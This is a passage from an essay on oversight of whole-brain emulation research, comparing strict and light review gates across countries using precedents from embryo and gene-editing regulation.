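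The team would still face some pressure if it wanted something from abroad. A foreign funder could ask for a review before giving money, and a journal could ask for one before publishing. Drug regulators could refuse test results from unreviewed emulations. A company that rented out chips could forbid unreviewed emulations in its terms of service, though it would rarely know what a customer was running. A worried colleague could report the work if a channel existed, but the body receiving the report would have no power to stop lawful work. If the team funded itself, owned its computers and didn't want customers or recognition, other countries could only try to persuade it or its government.

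Persuading the government may be more promising. Rebrikov also lived in the country where he wanted to work, and the Russian ministry's decision was the one that counted. But an emulation team wouldn't need couples and clinics as he did, so a government might not hear about its work in time.

The best opportunity comes earlier, when whoever completes the first map of a mouse brain decides how to release it. They could give access only to researchers who accepted conditions on running emulations built from it. Or they could publish the wiring and hold back the recordings of activity from the same animal, which would leave anatomists with most of what they need and make an accurate emulation harder to build. Withholding the recordings would give partial protection at best, because Philip Shiu and colleagues built their fly model largely from a published connectome. Pressure from funders and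 journals to share data openly would also make either choice harder.

### A strict gate in few countries or a light one in many?

Every requirement burdens the teams that obey it, and the teams most likely to obey would have behaved well anyway. If review takes two years, a careful group may fall behind a careless one abroad, lose its investors or leave the field. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics believes that Australia's interpretation of its law had a similar effect on research on embryo models. Patient advocates at Asilomar wanted oversight strong enough to prevent a scandal, but they did not want it to slow research on brain diseases.

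Whether a strict gate in a few countries prevents more suffering than a lighter gate in many depends on how many projects each covers and how often it works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten teams in the world can emulate a mouse, and each would cause serious suffering if nobody reviewed its plans. Countries with four of the teams adopt a strict gate, and two of the four leave. If the gate prevents the suffering in 90 percent of the projects it covers, it prevents 1.8 cases on average. Suppose instead that countries with eight of the teams adopt a lighter gate, and only one team leaves. The lighter gate covers seven projects, so it prevents more cases than the strict one if it works more than about 26 percent of the time. If no team left the strict countries, their gate would prevent 3.6 cases, and the lighter gate would have to work more than 51 percent of the time to do better.

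Whether a strict gate would work better than a lighter one in more countries depends on how many teams would leave to avoid the strict one, and the evidence is mixed. Few American stem cell scientists seem to have emigrated, but they could find other funding at home. An emulation team could stay where it was and rent chips abroad. That makes a strict rule about running emulations easier to avoid than most embryo rules, and favours a lighter gate in more countries. The main argument against a lighter gate is that its committees may approve everything. Teams could also look for the most lenient committee, although that would be harder if each committee published its refusals and the applications that teams withdrew.

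A reasonable first version would ask every team to register before running any emulated animal. Full review would apply only to projects that met a trigger, such as the first emulation of a mammal or a plan to run a thousand copies. Japan takes a broadly similar approach to embryo models, but its guidelines are too new to show whether researchers accept them.

A gate should also be easy to remove if it turns out to be mistaken. WHO's experts advised that anyone imposing a moratorium should state either the conditions for lifting it or an end date, so that a temporary ban does not become permanent by default. An end date does not guarantee that a ban will end, since Congress keeps renewing the one-year rider on edited embryos. A gate for emulation might work better if it had an end date and the committee had to publish, before that date, how many projects it had reviewed, how long each review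 took and what each review changed.
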